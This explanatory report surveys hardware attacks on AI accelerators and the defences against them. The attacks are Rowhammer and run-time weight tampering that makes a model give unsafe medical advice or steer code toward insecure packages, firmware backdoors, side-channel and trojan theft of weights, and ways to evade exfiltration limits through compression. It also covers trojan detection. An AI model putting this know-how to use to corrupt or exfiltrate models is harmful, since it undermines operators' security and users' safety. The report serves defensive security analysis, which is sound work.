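Rowhammer attacks could reach some data centers, because cloud companies rent out the vulnerable workstation cards. But no one has publicly demonstrated Rowhammer changing a model on the kind of accelerator that runs the largest models.

HBM may still be vulnerable. Lin, Qu and Saileshwar cite laboratory tests in which bits in an older generation of HBM chips began to flip after about 20,000 accesses. They also point out that newer memory has error correction built into the chip, which could hide single flips from researchers. According to the GPUBreach paper, NVIDIA's notice lists Hopper and Blackwell, two generations of data center GPUs, among those that may be affected.

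### The Eclypsium demonstration

Rowhammer lets an attacker with few system privileges corrupt memory. On October 29, 2026, Eclypsium published a demonstration, carried out with NVIDIA, of what could happen to a model once an attacker has compromised the server running it.

In the demonstration, changing a model's weights at run time shifted its geopolitical forecast and led it to give unsafe medical advice. CNN published the first news report, Lyngaas's *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows* (2026). Eclypsium's *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (2026) says that such a compromise could affect a model's reasoning without being visible to traditional security controls. A shifted forecast is much harder to notice than GPUHammer's ruined classifiers, and the weights could be changed after the model had passed its safety tests.

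*Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure* (Geller, 2026) describes the accompanying report, which lists the layers that control a running model: software, firmware, memory controllers, management processors and input-output devices. Eclypsium considers the host the easiest target because it depends on an operating system and graphics drivers that an attacker might compromise. The report suggests that someone could bias a coding model toward choosing an unsafe software package or weakening the checks on a website's security certificate.

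NVIDIA replied that memory access protections block this route. That is a reasonable answer for a server where the protections are on and the attacker can't turn them off, but it is less reassuring if the attacker controls the software that configures them. GPUBreach showed that one memory protection, the IOMMU, can fail to contain an attack. In that case a compromised GPU was attacking the host, so the result doesn't refute NVIDIA's reply about attacks on the model's memory.

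The demonstration also assumes the attacker has a lot of access. Someone who controls the host could simply replace the model file or edit the answers before they reach the user. Changing the weights in memory is useful mainly because it avoids checks on the model file.

Eclypsium sells tools for securing AI infrastructure and presents them as a way to meet government security standards, which is a reason for caution about how common or urgent it says the problem is. But NVIDIA's participation makes the basic finding more credible, because a hardware vendor has little to gain from exaggerating a weakness in systems built around its own products.

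### Firmware and management controllers

The baseboard management controller (BMC), which staff use to restart, repair and update a server remotely, keeps working when the main system is off. An attacker who takes it over gets much of the same control, and ordinary security software doesn't inspect it.

In an article on AI supply chains, Eclypsium warns that attackers could use vulnerabilities in the baseboard management controller (BMC) to remotely install a lasting backdoor in NVIDIA's DGX servers. The backdoor could then control all the software on the server, including language models, their training data and their results, according to the article. No one is known to have carried out this attack, and the article also promotes Eclypsium's products.

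NVIDIA's research gives the warning some independent support. Its security researchers found 18 vulnerabilities in management controllers and wrote nine working exploits for them, which shows that attackers could use at least some of the flaws. But these findings concern control of the management system. An attacker who wanted to change a model's answers in a particular way would still have to find the right data in memory and know what to change.

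Vendors can usually fix such flaws with a firmware update, but the update may not remove a backdoor that is already installed. Malicious firmware can survive a reinstallation of the operating system and may interfere with the update meant to replace it. One defense is attestation, in which a chip signs a statement about the software it is running.

### How these routes compare with a trojan

| Route | Access needed | Main cost to the attacker | How long it lasts | Repair |
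|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware trojan | The chip's design or manufacture | Infiltrating the supply chain and planning far ahead | The life of the chip | Replace the chip |
| Rowhammer | Permission to run programs on a vulnerable card | Expertise, and hours or days of searching on each card | Changed weights last until someone reloads the model | Reload the model; turn on ECC |
| Compromised driver or operating system | Administrator control of the host | Breaking into the server, or recruiting an insider | Until someone reinstalls the software | Reinstall clean software |
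| Firmware or BMC implant | A firmware flaw, administrator access or handling of the server | Expertise in that particular firmware | Often survives reinstallation of the operating system | Restore clean firmware, or replace the part |

For most attackers, software and firmware attacks are easier than a hardware trojan. They can start once they know the target, work with the model that is running, and try again after a failure. A trojan's designer has to commit to a plan before the chip is made.

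Some of the repairs in the table are incomplete. Reloading a model removes the flipped bits but leaves the card just as vulnerable, and GPUThor showed that ECC is only a partial remedy. After a root-level attack, the operator also has to consider what else the attacker may have changed. Still, operators can fix most of these problems without buying new accelerators.

A hardware trojan is more persistent than memory faults or compromised firmware, and it can affect more machines. It survives every reload, reinstallation and firmware update, and a single change to a design could end up in every chip made from it. An attacker using Rowhammer has to search each card for vulnerable bits, because they differ from card to card. A compromised firmware update could spread across many servers, but defenders can compare the firmware with a clean copy, which may not exist for a chip.

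## Stealing weights through side channels and leaking chips

An attacker may want to copy a model instead of changing it. Someone who has the weights can run the model on their own machines, strip out its safety training and search it for weaknesses. Even an untampered accelerator leaks some information through side channels, such as its power use. An attacker could design a trojan to send out the weights over a covert channel, which is a hidden path for data.

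### How a calculation leaks

Transistors draw a little extra current when they switch between 0 and 1, so a chip's **power use** depends on the numbers it is processing. The changing currents also produce **electromagnetic emissions**, which a small probe can pick up at the chip's surface and an antenna can sometimes pick up from across a room. **Timing** reveals other details, because a large layer takes longer to compute than a small one and some chips save time by skipping multiplications by zero. When several customers use one machine, their programs compete for **shared resources** such as memory and the links between GPUs, so one customer can infer what another's program is doing from delays in their own.

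*Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi, 2026) explains that an attacker can often get hold of a camera, drone or car and measure its chip directly, while in a shared data center the attacker may be another customer who runs only software.

A model's architecture, the number, types and sizes of its layers, is usually the easiest thing to infer. Each layer produces its own pattern of chip activity for a certain time, so the side-channel signal contains a series of recognizable segments.

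Recovering a weight takes much finer measurement. Suppose a chip's running total is 5, or 0101 in binary. Changing it to 6 (0110) flips two bits, while changing it to 7 (0111) flips only one and draws slightly less power. An attacker who knows the model's inputs can calculate how many bits would flip for every possible value of a weight. The value whose predictions correlate best with the measured power over many inputs is probably the right one, provided the attacker has enough measurements for the correlation to stand out from the noise of the chip's other activity.

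An 8-bit weight has 256 possible values and a 16-bit weight has 65,536, few enough for a computer to try them all quickly. But if the chip adds up the products of four 8-bit weights before storing the result, the attacker may have to guess all four together, which means 2³², or about 4.3 billion, combinations.

### Recovering a model's architecture

In *TPUXtract*, Kurian, Dubey and colleagues (2025) recovered the architectures of models running on Google's Edge TPU, a small accelerator for devices outside data centers. They removed the fan and heat sink from a development board and held a probe over the chip. They then compared the signal from each layer in turn with signals from layers they ran themselves. The method identified the layers' settings with 99.91% accuracy in tests that included image networks such as ResNet-50. It recovered no weights, and they assumed that the attacker can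 load other models onto the same device.

Xiao, Feng and colleagues worked from much farther away. In *Peering Inside the Black-Box*, a paper for a February 2026 security conference, they used an antenna to pick up emissions from five models of NVIDIA consumer card. Their system, ModelSpy, identified the right type of layer for 97.6% of the moments in the signal and got 94.0% of the layers' settings right. A concrete wall made little difference. On the card they tested at different distances, both figures were still above 80% at five meters, but layer-type accuracy fell to 42.3% at seven meters.

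These percentages are averages over parts of a model, so 97.6% is not the share of models that ModelSpy reconstructed perfectly. For ResNet-101, which has many layers, about 20% of the layer sequence would have needed correcting. Accuracy also averaged only 70.5% when the researchers trained the system on one generation of cards and tested it on another. Even so, when they used an imperfectly reconstructed architecture to design images that would fool the original model, their success rate was about 20 percentage points higher than with a mixture of standard architectures.

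Customers who share a machine can spy on each other without an antenna. *Beyond the Bridge* (Zhang, Nazaraliyev and colleagues, 2024) used congestion on NVLink, NVIDIA's fast connection between GPUs, to identify which application someone else was running, without special permissions. Two cooperating programs could also use the congestion as a covert channel carrying 45.5 kilobits per second. *NVBleed* (2025) covers two generations of NVLink and includes an attack that crosses between virtual machines, the software partitions that cloud companies use to keep customers apart. Leaky DNN, an earlier attack described by Mohammadi and colleagues, recovered the sizes of a model's layers from delays when a GPU switches between programs.

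### Recovering the weights

*CSI NN*, published by Batina and others in 2019, is the usual starting point for work on stealing weights. The researchers measured emissions from microcontrollers, the simple processors in household devices, and recovered the layers and weights of small neural networks. Microcontrollers are comparatively easy to attack because they run operations one at a time. According to Kurian and colleagues, the method didn't recover biases (constants that neurons add to their sums) and failed to extract the parameters on a 32-bit microcontroller.

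Weights are harder to steal from GPUs because many calculations happen at once. *BarraCUDA* (Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2023) reported the first recovery of weights from a GPU through physical measurements. The attack targeted two small NVIDIA boards for robots and cameras, the Jetson Nano and Jetson Orin Nano, running a version of the image classifier EfficientNet. The attacker needs to know the model's architecture, open the device, place a probe on it and have an identical device to practice on.

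On the Jetson Nano, the team recovered 9,564 weights and biases from the first two layers. This required up to 20 million measurements, which took ten days to collect and another day or two to align. Each weight then took about six minutes to calculate, or roughly 40 days for all of them on one machine. An attacker could divide this work among many machines. On the newer board, the team recovered 316 weights, all from the first layer. In the next layer, the chip combined four weights at a time, and the researchers didn't have the computing power to try every combination. The whole network has millions of weights. The researchers believe a well-funded company or government could extract a complete model, but nobody has demonstrated this.

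NVIDIA acknowledged the findings and advised users to prevent physical access to their devices.

In March 2026, some of the same researchers attacked the tensor cores, a more modern part of the GPU that multiplies whole blocks of numbers and that most large models now rely on. In *Kraken*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) measured the tensor cores of a Jetson Orin Nano and recovered all 288 weights in the first layer of a two-layer network. They controlled the network's inputs so that only one unknown weight affected each result.

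The improvement over *BarraCUDA* is hard to measure. The researchers write that the older attack needed millions of measurements, but *BarraCUDA* reports an average of 300,000 per weight on the same type of board. For the new attack, they give the average as 300,000 in one sentence and 100,000 in the next. A refined version of the method succeeded on one weight with about 10,000.

The *Kraken* paper also comes closest to an attack on a language model's weights. The researchers ran Llama 3.2 1B, which has about a billion weights, on an RTX 4090, a powerful consumer graphics card, and placed an antenna one meter away, behind glass. They assumed that the attacker already knew the first seven weights in each of three groups, and tried to find the eighth. After two million measurements, the correct value ranked first among 5,106 candidates in one group, fifth in another and twelfth in the third,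 so they identified one of the three weights outright. They describe the experiment as proof that weights leak at this distance and say that exploiting the leak "is not yet practical".

Some recent work targets users' data instead. *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (October 2026) describes recovering prompts and replies from the emissions of local devices running language models. In *Leaking at the Edge*, Pankner, Gnad and colleagues recovered a model's inputs from an Edge TPU. They call attacks that need this kind of physical access "not feasible in cloud or data center environments".

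### The gap to a frontier model

None of these experiments comes close to stealing a frontier model. The 9,564 values recovered in *BarraCUDA* would be about one in every seven million weights of a 70-billion-weight model. A frontier model also runs on many large GPUs at once, in a guarded building, with requests from many users mixed together.

| Attack | Hardware and access | What the attacker recovered | Main gap to a frontier model |
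|---|---|---|---|
| CSI NN | Microcontrollers; probe at the chip | Layers and weights of small networks | Simple processors doing one operation at a time |
| TPUXtract | Edge TPU; probe at the chip | Architecture | No weights; a small, single chip |
| ModelSpy | Consumer GPUs; antenna up to 6 meters away | Most of the architecture | No weights; multi-GPU systems left to future work |
| NVLink attacks | Servers with several GPUs; software on the same machine | Which application is running | No weights; attacker must share the machine |
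| BarraCUDA | Jetson boards; probe at the chip | 9,564 parameters on one board, 316 on the other | First layers only; millions of weights left |
| Kraken, close range | Jetson Orin Nano; probe at the chip | All 288 weights in one layer | Tiny network; attacker controls the inputs |
| Kraken, long range | RTX 4090; antenna 1 meter away | One of three targeted weights | One consumer card; neighbouring weights already known |

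Horvath and colleagues didn't test their method on data center GPUs, but they expect it would work on them at greater cost, perhaps with several probes on each chip. An attacker would have to place the probes inside running servers, and with that much access might find it simpler to copy the weights from storage.

The gap is smaller for companies that adapt a public model. A common method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), adds a comparatively small set of new weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. An attacker can download the public model and only needs to recover the added weights. But *Kraken* acknowledges that language models pose another problem. They first convert text into fixed lists of numbers, so an attacker can't freely choose the values that reach the weights.

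### Chips built to leak

A trojan in the chip can read the weights directly, so the attacker doesn't have to reconstruct them from faint signals. *Stealing AI Model Weights Through Covert Communication Channels* (Barbaza, Díaz-Rizo and colleagues, October 2025) describes a trojan for devices that contain both an AI accelerator and a radio. The designer or the foundry inserts it, for themselves or for someone else. The trojan hides one byte of the model in each Wi-Fi transmission. An eavesdropper within range, typically 30 to 50 meters indoors, collects the bytes and reassembles the weights. The eavesdropper needs to know the model's architecture but doesn't need physical access to the device.

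The researchers tested four models, one of them in two versions. They calculated each model's transmission time by dividing its size by 3,105 bytes per second.

| Model | Task | Size | Time to send once |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5, 8-bit version | Handwritten digits | 61 kilobytes | 20 seconds |
| LeNet-5, 32-bit version | Handwritten digits | 247 kilobytes | 79 seconds |
| YOLO11n | Finding objects in images | 10.5 megabytes | 56 minutes |
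| Spiking network | Hand and arm gestures | 17.0 megabytes | 1 hour 31 minutes |
| MobileNetV3-Large | 1,000 image categories | 21.9 megabytes | 1 hour 58 minutes |

(A spiking network is one whose neurons communicate in brief pulses.)

Reception errors can spoil the stolen copy. With a strong signal, fewer than one bit in 100 million was wrong, and every model kept its original accuracy after a single transmission. At the weakest signal that usually supports fast Wi-Fi, about seven bits in 10,000 were wrong, which sharply reduced the accuracy of every model except the 8-bit LeNet-5. The eavesdropper can correct errors by receiving the weights several times and taking the most common value for each bit. Three copies were enough for the 32-bit LeNet-5, and nine were enough for all the models. Receiving nine copies of the largest model would take almost 18 hours, compared with about two hours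 for the single copy needed when reception is good.

The trojan barely changed the size of the radio circuit and didn't noticeably affect power use or ordinary communication. But the prototype contained no AI accelerator, because the FPGA board was too small for one. The researchers supplied the weights from outside, so they demonstrated the radio link but not the theft of weights from a working accelerator.

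Their argument that the trojan would escape detection is also mixed. They write that the covert channel gets past all known defenses, but then cite a detector that recognizes it after training on examples of such channels. They expect that detector to be unreliable against a new type of channel.

This attack has little direct bearing on data center GPUs, which don't contain Wi-Fi transmitters. A trojan in such a GPU would need another way to send data out, and the paper doesn't study any.

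Many analog neural chips store each weight as the electrical resistance of a memristor, a component that also performs the multiplication. Sorrentino, Picek and colleagues (2026) survey side channels and trojans in such hardware in *Emerging Threats and Countermeasures in Neuromorphic Systems*. They caution that studies of the components often don't define what the attacker knows, can reach or wants. They also distinguish results from simulations from those on fabricated chips, which matters for any claim about recovering weights. Frontier models run on digital chips, so results from analog ones don't carry over to them.

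### Hardware in RAND's security levels

The RAND Corporation, a US research institute, supplied much of the vocabulary for this subject in a 2024 report, *Securing AI Model Weights*. The report lists 38 attack vectors, or ways someone might steal a model, from unpatched software to bribery. Several involve hardware. In the list as Nevo reproduces it in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, breaking a device's physical protections counts as unauthorized physical access, and compromising equipment a company uses counts as a supply chain attack. RAND's list also includes side channels.

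RAND also defined five security levels by the strongest attacker that a company could probably stop:

- Security Level 1: amateurs;
- Security Level 2: skilled individuals looking for easy opportunities;
- Security Level 3: criminal groups and insiders;
- Security Level 4: routine operations by the most capable state hackers;
- Security Level 5 (SL5): the same states' top-priority operations.

An attacker who can plant a trojan in a commercial accelerator probably belongs at one of the top two levels.

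The most detailed public plan for SL5 is *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, March 2026), a preliminary draft written for the SL5 Task Force. This nonprofit wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. The draft describes an opponent equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. It concentrates on measures that take years to prepare, including new hardware.

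It calls for accelerators that protect the weights even if an attacker controls the server around them. The accelerator should encrypt data on its links to other accelerators, resist physical tampering, run only approved code, and itself control whether the server can read its memory. Current products fall short. For example, NVIDIA's Blackwell chips depend on the server's main processor for part of their protection, and vendors exclude physical attacks from the threats they promise to stop.

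Like memory encryption, most of these features offer little protection against a trojan in the accelerator itself. The draft deals with this risk through supply chain controls such as physical inspection, tests for counterfeit parts, screening of developers and a choice of suppliers.

Thiergart and colleagues thank, among others, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, OpenAI's chief information security officer and a former chief information security officer of Google DeepMind for contributing to their draft, but note that this doesn't imply endorsement. The contributions still show that security staff at these companies take hardware threats seriously. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) recommends a narrow, hardened interface to the weights, with monitoring for attempts to copy them. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, has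 published a proposal for a national program to reach SL5, and hardware security comes first on its list of needs.

### Shielding, masking and isolation

**Shielding** blocks emissions with metal. *Kraken* reports that it would stop the long-range leak in the paper's experiment without changing the chip. It does much less against someone who can open the server and put a probe inside the shield. The SL5 draft calls for shielded racks, radio shielding for the building and filtered power supplies. These are expensive to add later, which is one reason the draft recommends that companies plan their facilities years ahead.

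Xiao and colleagues suggest two other defenses against ModelSpy. An operator could transmit radio noise near the GPU, but this might disrupt Wi-Fi. Or the GPU could run dummy models alongside the real one to disguise its signal, which would slow down the real one.

Masking splits each secret number into random parts and computes on the parts separately, so no single measurement depends directly on the secret. Shuffling changes the order of the calculations. Both were developed to protect encryption chips, and both slow the computation. They are also difficult to add to an existing accelerator, because masking needs different circuits and shuffling is usually designed for chips that do one operation at a time.

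Kurian, Dubey and colleagues (2025), in *No TPU Left Behind*, found a way to protect an unmodified Edge TPU. They trained several versions of each layer, with different weights but similar accuracy, and switched between them at random. To test for leakage, they compared measurements for a fixed input with measurements for random inputs, using a standard statistic:

*t = (μ₁ − μ₂) / √(σ₁²/N₁ + σ₂²/N₂)*

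Here *μ* is the average signal in each set, *σ²* is its variance and *N* is the number of measurements. Switching between versions increases the variance, which brings *t* closer to zero. A value below 4.5 counts as no detectable leak. Most of the protected network met that standard, and accuracy changed by less than 1%. However, the model's size and running time grow in proportion to the number of versions, which would be a serious burden for a model that already fills many GPUs. A network that passes the test may also still leak detectably to an attacker who takes more measurements, because *t* tends to rise with *N*.

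**Isolation** between customers works against attacks that rely on shared hardware. The surest form gives one customer the whole machine, including the links between its GPUs, but wastes any capacity that customer doesn't use. Virtual machines are cheaper, but *NVBleed* showed that they are less reliable. Some of the leaks it found came from activity counters on the NVLink connection, and a cloud company might be able to hide those counters from customers. Delays from congestion also leak information, and they are harder to remove while customers share the link.

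None of these measures would stop a trojan that reads the weights inside the chip and sends them out over an ordinary network connection.

### Limits on outgoing data

A frontier model's weights take up far more space than the text it normally sends to users, so a data center can limit how much data leaves each day and still serve its customers. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) points out that if only 10 gigabytes leave the building, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes, whatever method they used.

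The limit on outgoing data helps even if the accelerator is compromised. A trojan might disguise the weights as ordinary replies, but they still have to pass through the same connection and count toward the same total. The operator does have to trust whatever enforces the limit. This could be a connection that physically can't carry more data, which is simpler to check than an accelerator. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) suggests setting the rate low enough that staff would have time to notice and stop an attempt to copy the weights.

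The minimum time needed to steal a model's weights is their size divided by the permitted transfer rate. If the weights take up 140 gigabytes and the limit is 1.4 gigabytes a day, sending them all would take at least 100 days. But the thief can compress them first. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites preliminary work suggesting that about one bit per weight may be enough if the thief can retrain the model afterwards. If the weights were originally stored at 16 bits each, that would cut the minimum from 100 days to a little over six.

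Defenders can use compression too. Ordinary text compresses better than weights do, so compressing the model's replies allows a tighter limit on outgoing data. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* proposes that the most capable models only answer short questions from a weaker model, which would write the full reply outside the restricted area. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) recommends making weights harder to compress and limiting transfers between systems inside the data center.

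Anthropic announced in 2025 that it had introduced controls of this kind. The SL5 draft would require a physical limit on data transfers around the systems that hold the weights, in case the other measures fail. The burden would fall mainly on developers. They would have to use encrypted drives for any transfer above the limit, and Thiergart and colleagues concede that training one model across several sites might become impossible.

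A limit on the data center's network connection misses several other ways out:

- **Other copies.** The limit has to cover every connection from every place that stores the weights. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) describes how an attacker who copies an encrypted backup elsewhere may only need to get a small decryption key out of the protected site.
- **Physical removal.** Someone can carry a drive out of the building, and sending large transfers on drives creates more opportunities to do so.
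- **Radio and other emissions.** Signals like those in the Wi-Fi attack don't pass through the network cable, so they require shielding or a ban on transmitters.
- **Learning from the model's answers.** A customer can train another model on the replies, or use many queries to estimate some of the weights. The replies are legitimate traffic, so companies have to look for suspicious patterns of use.
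- **Small secrets.** Encryption keys, training methods and a description of the architecture can all fit within a normal day's allowance.

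## Finding a trojan in a design or a finished chip

The safeguards in the previous section limit what a trojan can send out, but they don't reveal whether a chip contains one. To find out, an inspector can examine the design before manufacture, test and measure the finished chip, or take the chip apart and photograph its circuits.

### Examining the design

An engineer who reviews a design's source text may notice a circuit with no obvious purpose, but nobody can read a whole modern chip this way. Such chips have hundreds of millions to tens of billions of logic gates, according to *ADVERSARIAL* (Popryho, Pal and Partin-Vaisband, 2026). Vendors also often deliver IP cores as lists of gates, which are much harder to read than source text.

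Formal verification uses software to prove that a circuit obeys a stated rule for every possible input. A rule might be that a multiplier's output equals the product of its inputs. The proof would exclude even a wrong answer that occurs for one input in a trillion, which ordinary testing would almost certainly miss. But the proof covers only the stated rule, so a multiplier could satisfy this one and still copy its inputs to another part of the chip.

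To rule out every trojan, engineers would need a complete description of what the circuit is allowed to do. Popryho and colleagues note that this is possible only for restricted kinds of design. The number of states to check also grows exponentially with the circuit's size, so companies usually verify a large chip in parts.

A faster method is to search the list of gates for unusual structures, since a trojan's trigger often connects to its surroundings in ways that ordinary circuitry doesn't. Some legitimate circuits also look unusual, such as those that switch off idle parts of the chip to save power, so simple versions of this search flag many harmless gates.

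### AI-assisted checks

Popryho and colleagues trained a model to learn the common connection patterns in a design and rank every gate by how far it departs from them. The method needs the list of gates but not a clean copy of the design or labeled examples of trojans. The researchers tested it on versions of 14 base circuits with trojans inserted, and counted how many of the trojan's gates ranked in the top 10%.

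On average, the top 10% contained 60% of the trojan gates. The share was 90% on each of the six larger designs, which had between 14,000 and 9.9 million gates, but ranged from 10% to 100% on the eight small ones. The paper reports an average score of 0.84 in its table but 0.81 in its conclusion, on a standard measure of ranking quality where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The individual results average 0.84.

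An analyst doesn't have to find every gate in a trojan, because recognizing one could lead to the rest. But the top 10% of the largest design is still almost a million gates, and for a chip with 10 billion gates it would be a billion. Commercial chips also have built-in test circuitry, which the small test circuits lacked. This circuitry can resemble a trojan, so the researchers recommend filtering it out first. Their larger designs were mostly small processors and encryption circuits, and they report no results for an AI accelerator. *TROJAN-GUARD* (2025), which describes another AI detector, criticizes earlier studies for covering too few kinds of hardware.

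Language models can also help by proposing threats and writing security tests. Hasan, Hasan and colleagues (2026) survey this work in *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification* and try it on NVDLA, an open-source accelerator design from NVIDIA. Their automated AI workflow examined the module that passes configuration requests to the rest of the accelerator. The workflow wrote tests to check whether the module verifies that a sender has permission, then ran them in simulation.

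The module accepted all 31 test requests, and the workflow flagged 30 of them as security violations because it detected the module passing them on. The other request went to an unused address that the simulation didn't monitor. Hasan and colleagues limit their conclusion to this module, since other parts of a real system might block unauthorized requests before they reach it.

The 30 flagged requests all tested for the same missing permission check, which is part of the published design. The researchers hadn't planted a trojan for the workflow to find, so the count is not a trojan detection rate. The survey warns that engineers need to confirm a language model's findings with simulation and formal proof.

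### Testing the finished chip

Functional testing means giving a chip inputs and comparing its outputs with the expected ones. It is cheap, doesn't damage the chip and can cover every chip that leaves the factory. It catches trojans that are always active and those whose triggers occur often.

Testing is unlikely to activate a trojan with a rare trigger. If the trojan responds to a single 64-bit value, a tester trying a billion values per second would need about 585 years to try all 2⁶⁴. Some tools generate inputs that are more likely to activate rarely used circuitry, but Popryho and colleagues report that these tools need a lot of computation on large designs. Testers also need expected outputs to compare with the chip's. If engineers get these by simulating a design that already contains the trojan, the chip will match the simulation even when the trojan is active.

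An inspector can also compare the chip's power use, emissions and timing with those of a golden reference, a chip or design known to be clean. Even an inactive trojan may draw a little current or slow the wires it connects to. Some chips contain ring oscillators, small circuits whose frequency shifts with the conditions around them. *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015) describes comparing these frequencies with those of a golden chip.

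These measurements can reveal changes made at the foundry, including some that would never appear in a list of gates. But they are less useful for small trojans, because slight variations in manufacturing make power use and speed differ even between chips of the same design. If ordinary chips differ by 2% and a trojan adds 0.1%, the inspector can't easily tell a tampered chip from a slightly unusual one. Most of the accelerator trojans described earlier reportedly made their circuits less than 1% larger.

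### The golden-reference problem

If a company designs an accelerator honestly and suspects only the foundry, it can use its layout as the golden reference. A chip that differs from that layout is suspicious.

Suppose the vendor of a purchased memory controller hid a trojan in it. Because the trojan is in the chip's layout and in every chip made from that layout, it can't be found by comparing the chips' power use or by comparing images of their circuits with the layout. These comparisons can only show whether the foundry followed the layout. A dishonest chip designer creates the same problem for the whole chip.

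In these cases, the inspector has to compare the design with its specification, using review, formal verification or a search for unusual structures. All three are weakest on large designs. A cloud company or government that buys finished accelerators normally gets neither the layout nor the list of gates, so it would need the designer's cooperation to carry out most of these checks, even if the designer is the party it distrusts.

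### Photographing the circuits

Imaging can reveal a trojan without activating it. A chip's logic consists mainly of standard cells, which are small ready-made circuits, with filler cells in the gaps. Someone at the foundry could put a logic cell where the design has filler, or replace one logic cell with another.

The best public evidence on finding such changes comes from *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (Puschner, Moos and colleagues, 2023). The study used four chips that Moos had designed during his doctorate, each from a different manufacturing generation. The generations are named after feature sizes, here from 90 down to 28 nanometers. Recent data center accelerators use generations of about 5 nanometers or less.

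Because the researchers couldn't insert trojans into existing chips, Moos altered the design files so that they no longer matched the chips (Ruhr University Bochum, *Detecting manipulations in microchips*, 2023). For each chip, he made it appear that someone had added four cells and replaced six. The inspectors didn't know what had changed or where.

They milled and etched away the silicon from the back of each chip to expose the lowest layer, which contains the cells, and took several thousand pictures with a scanning electron microscope. Software aligned the pictures with the design file and examined every cell. It found added cells by looking for vias, the small vertical connections that logic cells have and filler cells lack. It found replaced cells by comparing each cell with another with the same label.

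| | 90 nm | 65 nm | 40 nm | 28 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells examined | 453,850 | 571,060 | 917,819 | 1,467,851 |
| Area (square millimeters) | 2.09 | 1.85 | 1.05 | 0.96 |
| Added cells found | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Replaced cells found | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| False alarms | 136 | 6 | 15 | 360 |
| Hours to take the images | 34 | 23 | 53 | 36 |
| Hours to analyze them | 2 | 3 | 5 | 4 |

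The team found 37 of the 40 changes. All three misses were replaced cells on the 28-nanometer chip, where the method found only half of the replacements. The 517 false alarms affected 0.015% of the cells, but that is about 14 for every real change found, and a person would have to check each one. Some came from dust or debris, and on the smallest chip a hair could hide a whole row of cells.

Puschner and colleagues also assume that the original layout is clean, so their method doesn't address a dishonest designer or IP vendor. They photographed only the lowest layer, so their images might not show a change confined to the wiring above it, such as the swapped adder inputs described earlier.

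### Cells that look alike

Puschner and colleagues hoped that better microscopes, cleaner rooms and improved software would reveal the changes they had missed. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* tested whether better software would help by analyzing the same images with a new method. The method averages many examples of each cell type to remove noise, then compares the positions of the vias.

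The new method found all 24 replaced cells, including the three the original study had missed. On the 28-nanometer chip, it reduced false alarms about replaced cells from 343 to 91. But on the 65-nanometer chip, false alarms rose from 6 to more than 5,000, because the software mistook bright spots in the images for vias. The paper says the method reduced false alarms on three of the four chips, but its table shows a reduction on only two. On the 40-nanometer chip, false alarms rose from 11 to 16.

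More worryingly, some cells with different functions have the same pattern of vias, so this method can't tell them apart however clean the images are. The 28-nanometer library contained five such pairs, and the 90- and 40-nanometer libraries had one each. The researchers expect the problem to get worse in newer generations, although they examined only one library from each generation.

To show the consequences, they designed a trojan for a small processor but didn't manufacture it. Replacing two or three cells with lookalikes would let any program use functions reserved for the operating system. Visual inspection of this kind would have missed the trojan, but because it had no trigger, a test that tried to use a forbidden function would have exposed it.

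Designers can avoid the problem by not using the lookalike cells. An attacker could still insert one, but it would no longer resemble the cell it replaced. In a test on the 28-nanometer design, excluding all five pairs made the circuit only 0.013% larger and increased its power use by 0.022%.

Other changes to the layout can make it harder to insert a trojan, but they are not a complete defense. In a contest described in *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs*, four teams with 23 chip designers tried to protect 7-nanometer layouts against three expert attackers. Even the highly optimized layouts had some weaknesses the attackers could exploit.

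### Doping changes and the A2 trojan

Two older attacks show that a trojan can leave little for an inspector to see. In 2013, Becker and others described a trojan that changes only the doping of existing transistors, the small amounts of other elements that control how silicon conducts. The wires and the shapes of the transistors stay the same, so an ordinary image still matches the layout. A year later, Sugawara and others replied that electron microscopes can reveal such changes with the right technique. Inspectors therefore have to look for differences in material as well as shape, which would probably be costly across a whole chip, according to *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*. In 2016, Yang and others presented A2, an extremely small trojan that relies on analog effects, such as gradual changes in charge. Digital tests can miss it because they treat every signal as 0 or 1,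 and its size makes it hard to detect from power measurements. *T-TER* (2019) proposes defending against A2 by routing a chip's wires so that tampering leaves evidence.

### X-ray imaging

Electron microscopes image only the surface, so inspectors have to destroy the chip to reach its lower layers. X-rays can pass through the chip. In a technique called ptychography, researchers move a sample through an X-ray beam in tiny steps, and a computer combines the overlapping measurements into one image.

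According to the Paul Scherrer Institute's *New X-ray world record*, researchers at the Swiss laboratory achieved an X-ray imaging resolution of 15 nanometers in 2017 and 4 nanometers in 2024, which is fine enough to show individual transistors in a modern chip. But the team had to cut out a sample less than 5 micrometers wide, which destroyed the rest of the chip. The measurements took 40 hours, according to Fattaruso's *Imaging advance enables 3D maps of the smallest microchips*, although a better beam could in theory reduce that to one hour.

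A related method, laminography, can image flat objects without cutting out a sample. The Swiss group used it to image a 16-nanometer chip at a resolution of 18.9 nanometers. In *The Naked Chip*, Levi and Aeppli (2022) wrote that no hardware trojan can hide from this technique. But both also co-wrote *High-resolution, Data-driven 3D X-ray Imaging of Microchips using Ptychography* (Aidukas, Phillips and colleagues, 2025), which acknowledges that such methods are still too slow for large-scale chip inspection.

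They also require a synchrotron, a large particle accelerator that produces intense X-rays. Two synchrotron studies show that this work is still far from routine inspection. *Sub-8-nm resolution AKB-mirror-based hard X-ray ptychography via generalized Wirtinger projections* (2026) reports a resolution below 8 nanometers, but on a test chart. *BeST* (2026) covers one region of a commercial 40-nanometer microcontroller, which the researchers had thinned from the back.

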